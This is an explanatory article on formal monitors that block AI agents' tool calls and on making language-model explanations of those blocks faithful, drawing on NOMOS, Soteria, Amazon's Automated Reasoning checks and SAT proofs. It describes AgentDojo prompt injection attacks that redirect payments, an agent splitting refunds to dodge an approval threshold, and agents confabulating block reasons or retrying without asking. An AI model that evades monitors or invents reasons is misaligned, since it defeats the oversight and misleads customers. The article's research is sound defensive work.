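# Keeping natural language explanations faithful to formal verifier verdicts

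## What a faithful explanation of a blocked action is

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions such as issuing refunds, sending messages or changing records. Some companies place a formal monitor between the agent and its tools. This program checks each proposed action against rules written in a logical language, then allows or blocks it. When the monitor blocks an action, someone usually wants to know why, and the agent needs the reason in order to try something else. Few people can read the monitor's logical output, so developers may have a language model translate it into ordinary words. That explanation can be wrong even when the rules are exact and the block is correct.

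A small case contains most of the difficulty. A shop lets an agent handle refunds under three rules:

1. A refund goes to the card that paid for the order.
2. A refund above 100 dollars needs a manager's approval.
3. A refund must come within 30 days of the order.

The agent proposes to refund 180 dollars to card B. The customer paid for the order with card A, 12 days ago, and nobody has approved the refund. The proposal breaks rules 1 and 2 and satisfies rule 3, so the monitor blocks it. The customer asks what went wrong, and might get any of these answers:

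- The 30-day answer: "We only give refunds within 30 days, and that period is over."
- The approval answer: "A refund above 100 dollars needs a manager's approval, and no manager has approved this one."
- The two-rule answer: "Card A paid for the order but the refund would go to card B, and a refund above 100 dollars also needs a manager's approval, which is missing."

The 30-day answer is false, but many customers would accept it because return windows are familiar and few people count the days. The approval answer is true but leaves out the card, so a customer who acts on it will get a manager's approval and then be blocked again. Only the two-rule answer covers everything that has to change.

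Commercial monitors already enforce rules of this kind. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* describes a monitor that permits an agent's refunds below 1,000 dollars, so a refund of 500 dollars goes through and one of 2,000 does not. Rule 2 depends on an earlier event, and AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that require an approval before an action. Rule 1 compares the paying card with the receiving card. An AWS announcement, reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, describes a similar rule that requires a value in one call to match what an earlier call returned.

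### Verdict, certificate and checker

The monitor's decision, here "blocked", is its verdict. Other programs give other verdicts; a solver, for instance, decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. A certificate is data that comes with the verdict and lets a separate program, the checker, confirm it. The checker should accept a certificate only if the certificate establishes the verdict.

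The idea comes from algorithm design. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return both an output and a "witness", or certificate. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be colored with two colors so that every line joins points of different colors. A conventional program answers yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also returns the coloring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of lines if the answer is no. Colors have to alternate around a loop, so an odd loop would force one point to have both colors. To verify a no, the checker confirms that the loop exists in the network and counts its lines. The check does not depend on how the program found the loop, and the user does not need to know that every network that cannot be colored this way contains one.

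For the refund, the certificate can list rule 1 with the paying card A and the receiving card B, and rule 2 with the amount of 180 dollars and the empty approval record. The checker tests whether the cards differ, whether 180 is more than 100 and whether the approval is missing. If all three hold, the block is correct under the formal rules, even if the monitor has bugs.

One broken rule is enough to justify a block, so a certificate with rule 2 alone would also pass the checker. The refund certificate lists both broken rules because the designers of this monitor chose to report every violation. An approval is harder to certify because all three rules have to hold. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) describes the same asymmetry in model checkers, programs that test whether a system satisfies a property over time. A failed check usually came with a counterexample, a "certificate of badness"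 that a user could confirm by simulation, while a successful check came with nothing. The paper's remedy is to generate a proof for successful checks too. Beyer (2025), in *Certifying Software Verification*, applies this approach to programs that verify other software.

The user still has to trust the checker. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) examined checkers from LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. One LEDA program pairs up as many points of a network as possible, where only points joined by a line can be paired. The description of the algorithm and its code takes 15 pages, while the checker fits on one. Yet the checker did not test whether the proposed pairs were joined by lines in the network. They found the error by trying to prove the checkers correct by machine, which is feasible for a page of code but much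 harder for the program it checks.

### Formalization, decision and narration

Three steps lead from a written policy to an answer a customer can read. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) calls them formalization, decision and narration. Formalization translates the policy and the situation into logic, decision computes the verdict from that logic, and narration turns the verdict and its certificate into natural language. The certificate covers only the decision step, because it establishes a property of a formula.

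Suppose whoever formalized rule 2 typed 1,000 instead of 100. The monitor would still block the refund, but on rule 1 alone. The checker would accept the certificate, and an accurate explanation of it would include only the instruction to change the card. That explanation would match the formal rules but misstate the shop's policy. Narration can fail even when the formal rules are correct. For example, the certificate might list rules 1 and 2 while the model writes the 30-day answer. The checker would not catch this error because its input does not include the model's sentence.

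Narration has had much less attention than the other steps. According to Huang and Deng, earlier systems that combine language models with solvers, such as Logic-LM and LINC, were evaluated on whether the final outcome was right, and the last step was assumed to report the verdict correctly. In Huang and Deng's own formal model, the test is whether the text conveys the right yes or no. The refund case needs a stricter test, because all three answers state that the monitor blocked the refund but give different reasons.

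### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the reasons that produced the verdict, and plausible if it convinces its reader. The 30-day answer is plausible but unfaithful.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping plausibility and faithfulness separate. They were writing about neural networks that process language and complained that researchers often measured plausibility and reported it as faithfulness. In one of their examples, which resembles narration, a separate component trained on written explanations gives a reason for each of a model's decisions. Such training favors text that sounds right but doesn't guarantee that the text reflects the decision. In another example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes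 the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, worse than one the judge can see is poor.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility. Measuring how well people work with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct outputs, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

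They conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and ask for a graded measure. Their reasoning is specific to opaque models. An explanation of a neural network approximates a process that nobody can write out in full, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. A formal monitor is an easier case because the reasons for a block are in the certificate, which is finite and exact. A person or program that has the certificate can compare the explanation with it. The customer usually has only the explanation, so she cannot check it, and the warning that it may be wrong still fully applies to her.

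"The reasons that produced the verdict" needs qualifying, because a certificate shows why a verdict is correct, which may differ from how the program reached it. A solver can follow many dead ends before it finds a short contradiction, and Alkassar and colleagues state that users need not be concerned with how a program produces an output and its certificate. This matters little for a blocked refund, since the customer wants to know which rules the proposal broke, and the order in which the monitor evaluated them would not help her.

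### Soundness and coverage

The approval answer contains nothing false, but it is a poor explanation, so neither "faithful" nor "unfaithful" describes it well. Two measures are more useful here. An explanation is sound if the certificate supports everything it says. Its coverage is the share of the certificate's content that it conveys. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows both ideas from formal logic, describing soundness as "nothing but the truth" and coverage, which it calls completeness, as "the whole truth".

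Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, express both as fractions. Write F(C) for the set of facts in the certificate and F(E) for the set of facts that one can recover from the explanation. Then

soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(E)| / |F(E)|

coverage = |F(C) ∩ F(E)| / |F(C)|

If each broken rule counts as one fact, the refund certificate has two facts, and the answers score as follows. The last row adds an answer that reports all three rules as broken.

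| Answer | Soundness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day answer | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Approval answer | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Two-rule answer | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All three rules | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. An explanation can reach full coverage by including the whole policy, and it can avoid false reasons by giving none, as in "this refund violates our policy."

Rodriguez and colleagues treat soundness as a hard constraint and coverage as a choice that depends on the certificate and the audience. Listing every state in a ten-step path may only confuse the reader, but leaving states out of an inductive invariant (a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves) may invalidate the proof.

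An experiment by Kulesza and colleagues suggests the opposite. They gave 17 people without a computing background up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations that varied in soundness and completeness, and then scored how well each person understood the recommender. The group given the fullest and most accurate explanations took three of the top four scores, although the researchers had expected those explanations to overload people. They concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but participants found explanations with very low soundness more demanding and lost trust in them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation, reports the advice that Kulesza and colleagues drew from their results, which is to be sound and complete without overwhelming people. The review notes that the last part of this advice conflicts with the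 other two.

This is weak evidence against putting soundness first for blocked actions. The sample was very small, with seventeen people in four groups. The participants were also learning how a system works in general, and their least sound explanations were simplified models that imitated the real one using a single feature of the song. A customer with a blocked refund is dealing with one decision, and if the reason she gets is false, she will try to fix the wrong thing.

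### Confabulation

Confabulation is a fluent but false account of the reasons for a decision, given without intent to deceive. The term comes from the study of memory disorders, but healthy people confabulate too. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) discusses a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the rightmost pair, but when asked why, they mentioned qualities such as softness or color and never position. Psychologists still argue about whether position drove the choice, but softness and color cannot have set one pair apart because the stockings were identical. According to Bortolotti, people confabulate when they have no access to the causes of their choice and, without noticing this, fill the gap with something that fits their background beliefs.

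The US standards institute NIST applies the term to generative AI. *NIST Framework Risk Categories* (2026) quotes NIST's warning that "confabulated logic" offered to justify a system's answer may lead people to trust the output more than they should.

A refund agent can easily end up in the shoppers' position. According to the AWS announcement on HKU SPACE AI Hub, the agent does not see the policy logic. If the monitor returns a denial without a reason and the customer asks why, the agent can admit that it doesn't know, or it can make up a reason based on what refund policies usually contain, such as a 30-day limit.

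The guess might also be correct. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, notes that most definitions require a confabulation to be false and argues that they should not, because a patient with no access to his own biography may still state his age correctly by chance. Similarly, an agent that has never seen the certificate may produce the approval answer. Because the answer is correct, comparing it with the certificate will not expose it as a guess. This makes no difference to this one customer, but it matters over thousands of blocks because a guess at the usual reason is wrong whenever the actual reason is unusual.

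### Who reads the explanation

The user, who may be a customer or an employee, reads the explanation to decide whether to change the card, find a manager, contest the decision or give up. Coverage matters to this reader because every omitted rule can lead to another failed attempt.

Auditors and compliance officers read explanations afterwards, often many at a time, to judge whether the monitor applied the policy correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues at J.P. Morgan describe certificates as the evidence for regulatory assurance and note that the people who must act on them cannot read them. The monitor in the AWS tutorial logs its decisions for this kind of review. An omission can do more harm in an audit than it does to the customer. A refund to a card that did not pay for the order may indicate fraud, and explanations that mention only approval would hide every such attempt from the auditor.

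The third reader is the agent. PolicyLayer's *policy list*, a vendor's page about a competing monitor, states that a blocked agent receives a policy violation error, to which the operator can add a reason. The agent's next step depends on that reason. If it gets the 30-day answer, it may tell the customer that no refund is possible. If it gets the approval answer, it requests an approval and is blocked again. If it gets the two-rule answer, it can request an approval and also switch to card A.

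However, full coverage has a drawback when the reader is the agent. If the agent learns of the 100-dollar threshold, it could propose two 90-dollar refunds to card A, which would satisfy all three rules without approval. The shop could prevent this with a rule that keeps a running total, which AWS lists among the uses of temporal policies. It could also give the agent a shorter explanation than the one it keeps for the auditor.

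## How written policies become formal rules that block actions

The policy is formalized before the agent proposes any action. For each proposed action, the monitor then collects facts, evaluates the rules and returns a result. Mistakes at any of these steps carry over into the explanation.

Three recent systems handle the steps differently. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into simple rules, which a small program evaluates at each tool call without a solver. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent also writes a plan before it acts, and Dafny, a tool that proves properties of programs, checks the plan against the policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Automated Reasoning checks, a service Amazon sells that checks text instead of tool calls.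 It tests whether a chatbot's answer about, say, refunds follows from the company's policy, and the company can then send the answer, revise it or pass the case to an employee.

### Translating the policy

A NOMOS rule has an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" blocks a call until its condition holds. If a fact is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it. The shop's rule about managers' approval would be safer as a precondition, since a lost approval record would then stop the refund.

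To compile a policy into rules, a program splits it into clauses, a language model proposes candidate rules for each clause, and other programs test the candidates and write out those that pass. The model must choose each condition from a fixed list that a person prepared. It runs five times, and a majority vote discards candidates that appear only once or twice.

Yu and colleagues compiled two policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. The tests showed that 29 of the 79 candidate airline rules (37%) and 7 of the 53 candidate retail rules (13%) could not have worked as written, and these were repaired or rejected. After the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

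One of the retail defects would have stopped every conversation. The policy tells the agent to authenticate the user first by looking up the user's ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks all tools, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the user is authenticated. The agent could therefore never have met the condition. The compiler has a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition. It found both lookup tools in that table and among the tools the rule blocked, so it exempted them and kept the rest of the rule. Without this repair, the agent would have received an accurate reason for each block (the user is not authenticated) but would have had no way to authenticate the user.

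Other candidates required the user's confirmation before harmless lookups, or depended on an argument that the guarded tool does not take. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the tests for a separate batch of candidates, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model produced two of the same kinds of defect, so a better translator does not remove the need for tests.

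These tests check only a rule's structure, so a rule can pass them all and still reverse the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations from an agent that had run without a monitor. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

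He and colleagues rely on people for this step. A model drafts the specifications, and the researchers then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting and adding formulas. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline and 33 for the shop. The formulas describe the whole history of tool calls, so they can express order. This one requires a check that no flight has been flown before a cancellation:

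∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

In words, every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call c′ that checked the same reservation and confirmed that none of its flights had been flown. Other formulas track where data came from, such as whether a refund amount came from a lookup of the reservation.

Amazon's service splits the policy into passages, uses a model to translate each one into variables and rules for an SMT solver, and merges variables with similar descriptions. The company's own experts can then review the result. For those who cannot read logic, fixed templates translate the rules into English, so a language model cannot introduce new errors at this step.

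### Collecting the facts

NOMOS takes facts only from the fields of tool results and from the user's own messages. It does not accept the agent's assertions as facts, because they may originate with someone else. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. If the document contains a claim that the user has approved a transfer, the agent may repeat it, and a monitor that accepted the claim would let the transfer through.

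Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains instructions to send money to the attacker's account. The monitor blocks that transfer because the account was neither named by the user nor listed in the transaction history. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 trials without the monitor and in none with it. They also failed when the injected text claimed that the user had approved the payment.

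Under this restriction, the monitor also blocks payment of a genuine bill if its account number appears nowhere else. In AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, where agents often have to act on links and channels they find by reading, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%.

Tool results can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could become a permitted recipient by sending the user a small payment, which would put the attacker in the transaction history. AgentDojo's attacks cannot create transactions, so the zero result does not cover this case.

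*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reads tool calls directly but gets other facts by prompting a copy of the agent's model to extract them from the reasoning so far. The guarantee that an output satisfies every rule therefore holds only if the extraction is correct.

Amazon's service gets all its facts from text, so it must translate every answer it checks. Several models (three in the main experiments) independently translate the question and answer into premises and claims. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50, and the claim is that they can enter. A solver then compares the meanings of the translations. The confidence in a premise and claim is the share of translations that imply "if the premise holds, the claim holds" without contradicting the premise. If two of three models agree, the confidence is 2/3.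 By default, the service requires 3/3. Below that, it marks the translation as ambiguous and gives no verdict. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives "Can they take leave?" as an example of ambiguity, because nothing identifies "they".

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each. Of these 1,689 decisions, 1,131 were about valid answers and 558 about answers that were not valid.

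| Translation setting | Valid answers approved | Other answers wrongly approved | Reported soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 98.4% |
| Two of three agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) | 99.2% |
| Three of three agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 99.4% |

"Soundness" here means the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, not the soundness of an explanation, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers approved at the strictest setting, 10 (5.6%) were wrong, so agreement among three models does not guarantee a correct verdict. All three may have made the same mistake, or the rules may have been wrong, since nobody had reviewed the translated policies in this test. The low approval rate is deliberate. An and colleagues argue that in regulated industries a wrongful approval is far worse than an unnecessary referral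 to an employee.

### Evaluating the rules

Once the facts are available, NOMOS evaluates a call in microseconds. To measure its effect, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand and counted how many state-changing calls (those that alter a booking, an order or a customer's record) broke them. Violations fell from 66.3% of such calls (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) for the airline, and from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582) for the shop.

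The airline agent also made a third as many changes with the monitor on, so part of the improvement came from doing less. It still completed slightly more of its tasks, 47.6% against 39.2%, although that difference is within the margin of error. The rates without the monitor also depend on how one reads the policies' requirement that users confirm each change, but the reduction is large on either reading. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates are 36.8% and 13.6% without the monitor and 2.6% and 5.3% with it.

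Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One of these clauses restricts refunds to the original payment method or a gift card, which is close to rule 1 in the refund example. A monitor with this gap would block the 180-dollar refund only for the missing approval, and a faithful explanation would not mention the card.

Soteria evaluates the policy twice. The agent's plan is a graph in which each step is a tool call, with conditions that decide which step comes next. Dafny works out what must be true at each point and checks whether every call meets its tool's requirements, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path satisfies the policy. Suppose a plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked it within 24 hours, and cancels it. Dafny rejects this plan because no path checks whether any of the flights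 have already been flown. The agent gets a diagnosis and tries again, up to eight times.

An agent may stray from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call before it runs. The monitor adds the proposed call to the history and evaluates the formulas on the result. This needs no solver because the history is finite and every value in it is known. He and colleagues report no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models. But they counted violations against the same formulas the monitor enforces, so a working monitor would produce this result even if the formulas misrepresented the policy. Yu and colleagues' test is stronger because it uses separate rules.

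### What comes back after a block

Section 1 described a monitor that can return a bare refusal. All three of these systems return more than that.

| System | What it returns |
|---|---|
| NOMOS | An error with the rule's identifier and the policy requirement |
| Soteria, guided mode | Text with the broken requirement and the call to make first, alongside the rest of the plan |
| Soteria, strict mode | An error listing the actions the plan allows at this point |
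| Automated Reasoning checks | A finding with its type, the contradicting rules and the logical translation |

For the attacker's transfer, the NOMOS error contains the identifier BAN-AUTO-FBD-02, the requirement that the recipient be named by the user or appear in the transaction history, and a statement that the call did not run. NOMOS returns only one rule for each blocked call, so its error for the 180-dollar refund would omit either the card rule or the approval rule.

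Even a specific error message may not reach the user. In one airline conversation, the user confirmed a booking, the booking tool rejected the call because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. NOMOS blocked the second attempt because each confirmation covers only one attempt. In the message that Yu and colleagues quote, the agent blamed a "system restriction" and an automated policy gate, but did not tell the user that confirming again would have solved the problem. It gave the rule's identifier only in its note to the human agent who took over.

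Soteria responds to a premature cancellation with the message "No-Flown must precede Cancel-Resv on the same reservation" and an instruction to call No-Flown first. This tells the agent what to do next, but someone still has to translate the tool names for a customer. In strict mode, the monitor blocks every call that is not in the plan, so when a customer asks to cancel one reservation and look up another, it may block the lookup even though no policy forbids looking up a reservation. An agent that then told the customer "our policy does not allow this" would be making up the reason.

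Amazon's findings contain the most detail. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* lists seven types of finding. A claim is valid if the rules and premises imply it, invalid if they contradict it, and satisfiable if it could be true or false depending on facts the text leaves out. A finding is "impossible" if the premises conflict with the rules or the rules conflict with one another. The other three types cover text that is ambiguous, is too complex, or can't be translated. For an invalid claim, *AutomatedReasoningCheckInvalidFinding* lists three optional fields: the contradicting rules, the translation, and a warning about logical problems in the translation.

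Suppose the agent tells the customer that she can have the 180-dollar refund without approval. The finding would be "invalid" and would include rule 2 as the contradicting rule, along with a translation that sets the amount to 180 and the approval to false. If a model had misread the amount, the wrong number would be visible in the translation. An and colleagues state that the returned rules are enough to repeat the check with a separate theorem prover, so the finding can serve as a certificate even without a proof from the solver.

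### Faithful explanations of wrong verdicts

The mistyped refund limit in section 1 is an invented example of an explanation that matches the formal rules but misstates the policy. NOMOS documents actual cases involving wrong rules and wrong facts.

The airline's policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The compiled rule blocks every call to the flight-update tool for a basic economy reservation. But that tool also changes the cabin, which another clause allows for basic economy passengers who keep their flights. In a replay of recorded conversations, the rule blocked 15 attempts to change only the cabin, and the policy permitted at least four of them. In those cases, the explanation "Your ticket is basic economy, and basic economy flights cannot be modified" would be faithful to the rule's verdict, even though the block was wrong.

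A monitor made an error of fact in AgentDojo's travel tasks. One rule requires that the user asked for a change, and the monitor checks this by searching the user's messages for verbs such as "update" or "pay". A user asked the agent to add an event to a calendar, but "add" was not among the verbs, so the monitor found no request for a change and blocked the call. An explanation faithful to that verdict would be "You did not ask for this change", which is false.

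That user would know at once that the explanation is false, because she remembers what she asked for. The airline passenger would know only if she knew the rest of the policy. This is a good reason for an explanation to include the facts as well as the rule. A customer who is told "The refund is 180 dollars and no manager has approved it" can dispute the amount or the missing approval, which she can't do if she is told only that "refunds above 100 dollars need approval."

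### Showing the source clause

Wrong rules might be easy to spot if the explanation shows the original policy sentence beside the formal rule. NOMOS already stores that sentence, and its rules can be used to test the idea.

Showing a policy clause beside its compiled rule would expose some mismatches. Anyone who saw the telecom clause and rule together would notice that one requires an overdue bill and the other forbids it. Similarly, a clause for office tasks forbids forwarding content from emails and files to addresses the user did not name, but the rule's condition tests for links the user did not name. A reader who understands both the clause and the condition would notice the difference.

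For basic economy, the source clause agrees with the rule, so a passenger or auditor who compared them would become more confident in a wrong block. Only someone who also reads the clause about cabins can see the error. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so even people working from the whole policy missed it.

The clause also doesn't help when a rule is too weak, because then there is no block to explain. One travel clause requires the user to have requested a calendar event's title and participants, but its rule tests only whether the user asked for some change. An attacker's event got through because the user had asked the agent to send an email, which satisfied the rule. Only someone reviewing the rules would have seen that clause beside its rule.

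Careful review can also miss errors. He et al. compared formulas with clauses before their experiments, but still found wrongly encoded specifications when they audited the results.

Showing rules that conflict can work better than showing one rule with its source. An and colleagues translated an airline's refund policy that first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, including one for passengers denied boarding. The translation produced both rules but did not make the second an exception to the first. When the researchers tested the answer "if you were denied boarding you are eligible for a refund", the service returned "impossible" along with both rules, which made the missing exception easy to see. This depended on both clauses becoming rules. NOMOS rules can only block actions, so the permission to change cabins never became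 a rule that could conflict with the ban.

The source clause is therefore worth showing to auditors and policy owners, who can use it to catch errors within a single sentence, but it gives customers little protection.

### Checking translations by machine

Several research groups are trying to catch translation errors automatically. Bhat and colleagues have a model write a formal specification of the policy, code that checks the policy, and a proof in the proof assistant Lean that the code matches the specification. People then only need to review the specification, which is shorter than the code. The proof does not cover the step from the written policy to the specification, where the errors described above arose.

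Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, train a model to translate sentences into temporal logic, using formal verification results both to reward the model and to filter its output. *VeriTrans* (2026) uses a model to translate the formula back into English and accepts the formula only if the result is close enough to the original sentence. This check can miss an error that both translations share.

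*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a program, rather than a language model, to check a model's translation of an English sentence into a logical formula. The program analyzes the sentence with a hand-built grammar and derives the formulas the sentence could express. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. A solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of these readings. The program certifies the translation if it finds a match, rejects it if it has searched all the readings it supports without finding one, and abstains if it cannot complete the search.

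The program correctly classified all 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of which had one deliberate error in the formula. The best language model judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. A check that translated each formula into English and back accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas. The judges had about seven billion parameters or fewer, so the gap may be narrower for current large models.

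The main drawback is that the program abstains on some correct translations. On ProofWriter, a set of reasoning problems, it certified 77.8% of the correct reference translations. Each problem contains many sentences, and one uncertified sentence can block the answer. When Clark and Katz required certification of every sentence, all their answers were correct, but they could answer only 25.5% of the problems. A company that applied this method to its policy would have to translate or review many clauses by hand.

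A certified formula may also have an unintended meaning. The grammar allows "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P, so the program could certify "no refund is taxable" as a translation of "some refunds are not taxable." The program also works on one sentence at a time, so it would not reject a formula that bans all changes to basic economy flights when the sentence states that ban and the exception appears elsewhere.

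Catching errors that span several clauses requires tests on whole cases, such as NOMOS's replays or the question-and-answer tests in Amazon's service. An and colleagues used such tests and several hours of human review to revise the airline refund policy. On 62 test cases, some also used during the revision, wrongful approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers that the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%.

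## Proofs produced by SAT and SMT solvers

A monitor that has every fact about a proposed action can evaluate its rules directly, as NOMOS does. A monitor needs a solver when some facts are unknown or when it has to cover many cases at once. Amazon's service uses a solver because a chatbot's answer may leave out facts that the policy depends on, and Dafny uses one to check every path through an agent's plan. A SAT solver decides whether a set of statements about true-or-false variables can all be true at once. An SMT solver does the same for statements that also involve numbers and other kinds of data.

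The refund from section 1 doesn't need a solver, but it is small enough to show by hand what a solver's proof contains.

### Assignments and refutations

Five variables describe the refund: a (the refund is allowed), m (the cards match), g (the amount is above 100 dollars), p (a manager has approved) and d (the refund comes within 30 days). SAT solvers work on clauses, which are lists of alternatives where at least one must be true. The symbol ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

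| Number | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬a ∨ m | Rule 1: an allowed refund goes to the paying card |
| 2 | ¬a ∨ ¬g ∨ p | Rule 2: an allowed refund above 100 dollars has approval |
| 3 | ¬a ∨ d | Rule 3: an allowed refund comes within 30 days |
| 4 | a | The question: suppose the refund is allowed |
| 5 | ¬m | Fact: the cards differ |
| 6 | g | Fact: the amount is 180 dollars |
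| 7 | ¬p | Fact: nobody has approved |
| 8 | d | Fact: 12 days have passed |

These clauses cannot all be true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the monitor blocks the refund. If the refund went to card A with a manager's approval, clauses 5 and 7 would become m and p. The solver would then return "satisfiable" and an assignment in which all five variables are true. Anyone can check the assignment against the eight clauses. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) therefore calls the assignment the obvious certificate for a satisfiable formula.

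"Unsatisfiable" is harder to certify because it covers every assignment. Five variables have only 32 assignments, but a hundred variables have more than 10³⁰. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a bare "unsatisfiable" gives the user nothing to inspect. It can also be wrong. Philipp asked the widely used SMT solver z3 for a set B that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four elements when joined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but z3 returned "unsatisfiable". A monitor with a bug like this could block an action that no rule forbids.

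Whether a block or an approval needs a proof depends on the question put to the solver. With the clauses above, the solver checks whether the refund can be allowed, so a block needs a proof. Dafny looks for a path that breaks the policy, so approving a plan needs a proof, while rejecting it takes only one such path. In Amazon's service, "invalid" needs a proof that the claim contradicts the rules and premises, and "valid" needs a proof that the claim's negation contradicts them.

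### Two proofs of the same block

The basic step in these proofs is unit propagation. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. Clause 4 makes a true, which rules out ¬a in clause 1, so m must be true. But clause 5 requires m to be false, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

LRAT, a common proof format for SAT solvers, records this argument as the line "9 0 4 1 5 0". The line adds clause 9. The clause's alternatives would be listed between its number and the first 0. There are none, so clause 9 is the empty clause, which nothing can make true. The numbers between the two 0s are hints, the clauses that the checker should use, in order. Each hint except the last must force a new value, and the last must have only false alternatives. The final 0 ends the line.

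The checker accepts three of the following four lines as proofs of the same block.

| Line | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 0 4 1 5 0 | 4 forces a, 1 forces m, 5 fails | Accepted; uses the card rule |
| 9 0 4 6 7 2 0 | 4 forces a, 6 forces g, 7 forces ¬p, 2 fails | Accepted; uses the approval rule |
| 9 0 4 3 8 0 | 4 forces a, 3 forces d, 8 is true | Rejected; the 30-day rule gives no contradiction |
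| 9 0 4 3 1 5 0 | 4 forces a, 3 forces d, 1 forces m, 5 fails | Accepted; also lists the 30-day rule |

A valid certificate therefore proves that the rules forbid the refund but does not establish which reason to give the customer, because the card proof and the approval proof are equally correct. A solver can stop at the first contradiction it finds, so the order in which it processes the clauses may determine which rule the customer is told about.

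This also limits what soundness and coverage can measure, because both compare an explanation with its certificate. If the certificate is the approval proof, the approval answer has full soundness and full coverage, even though it omits the card. Section 1 avoided this problem by assuming a monitor that reports every violation. A solver's proof isn't guaranteed to include every violation, so a system that needs all the reasons has to request them separately.

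The last line in the table has the opposite problem. Clause 3 does force d, so the hint is legitimate, but the contradiction doesn't depend on it. If a program turned every hint into a reason, the customer would read that the 30-day rule contributed to the block. Reducing the proof to a minimal reason, from which nothing can be removed without losing the contradiction, would drop clause 3.

### DRAT and LRAT

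The refund needs only one line because the facts settle everything. Solvers usually have to derive intermediate clauses first. Philipp gives a small example with the clauses (1) x ∨ y, (2) x ∨ ¬y, (3) ¬x ∨ y and (4) ¬x ∨ ¬y. No clause forces a value on its own, so the proof has two steps:

- Step 5 adds the clause x, with hints 1 and 2. The checker supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y, and clause 2 fails, so x must be true.
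- Step 6 adds the empty clause, with hints 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 forces x, clause 3 forces y, and clause 4 fails.

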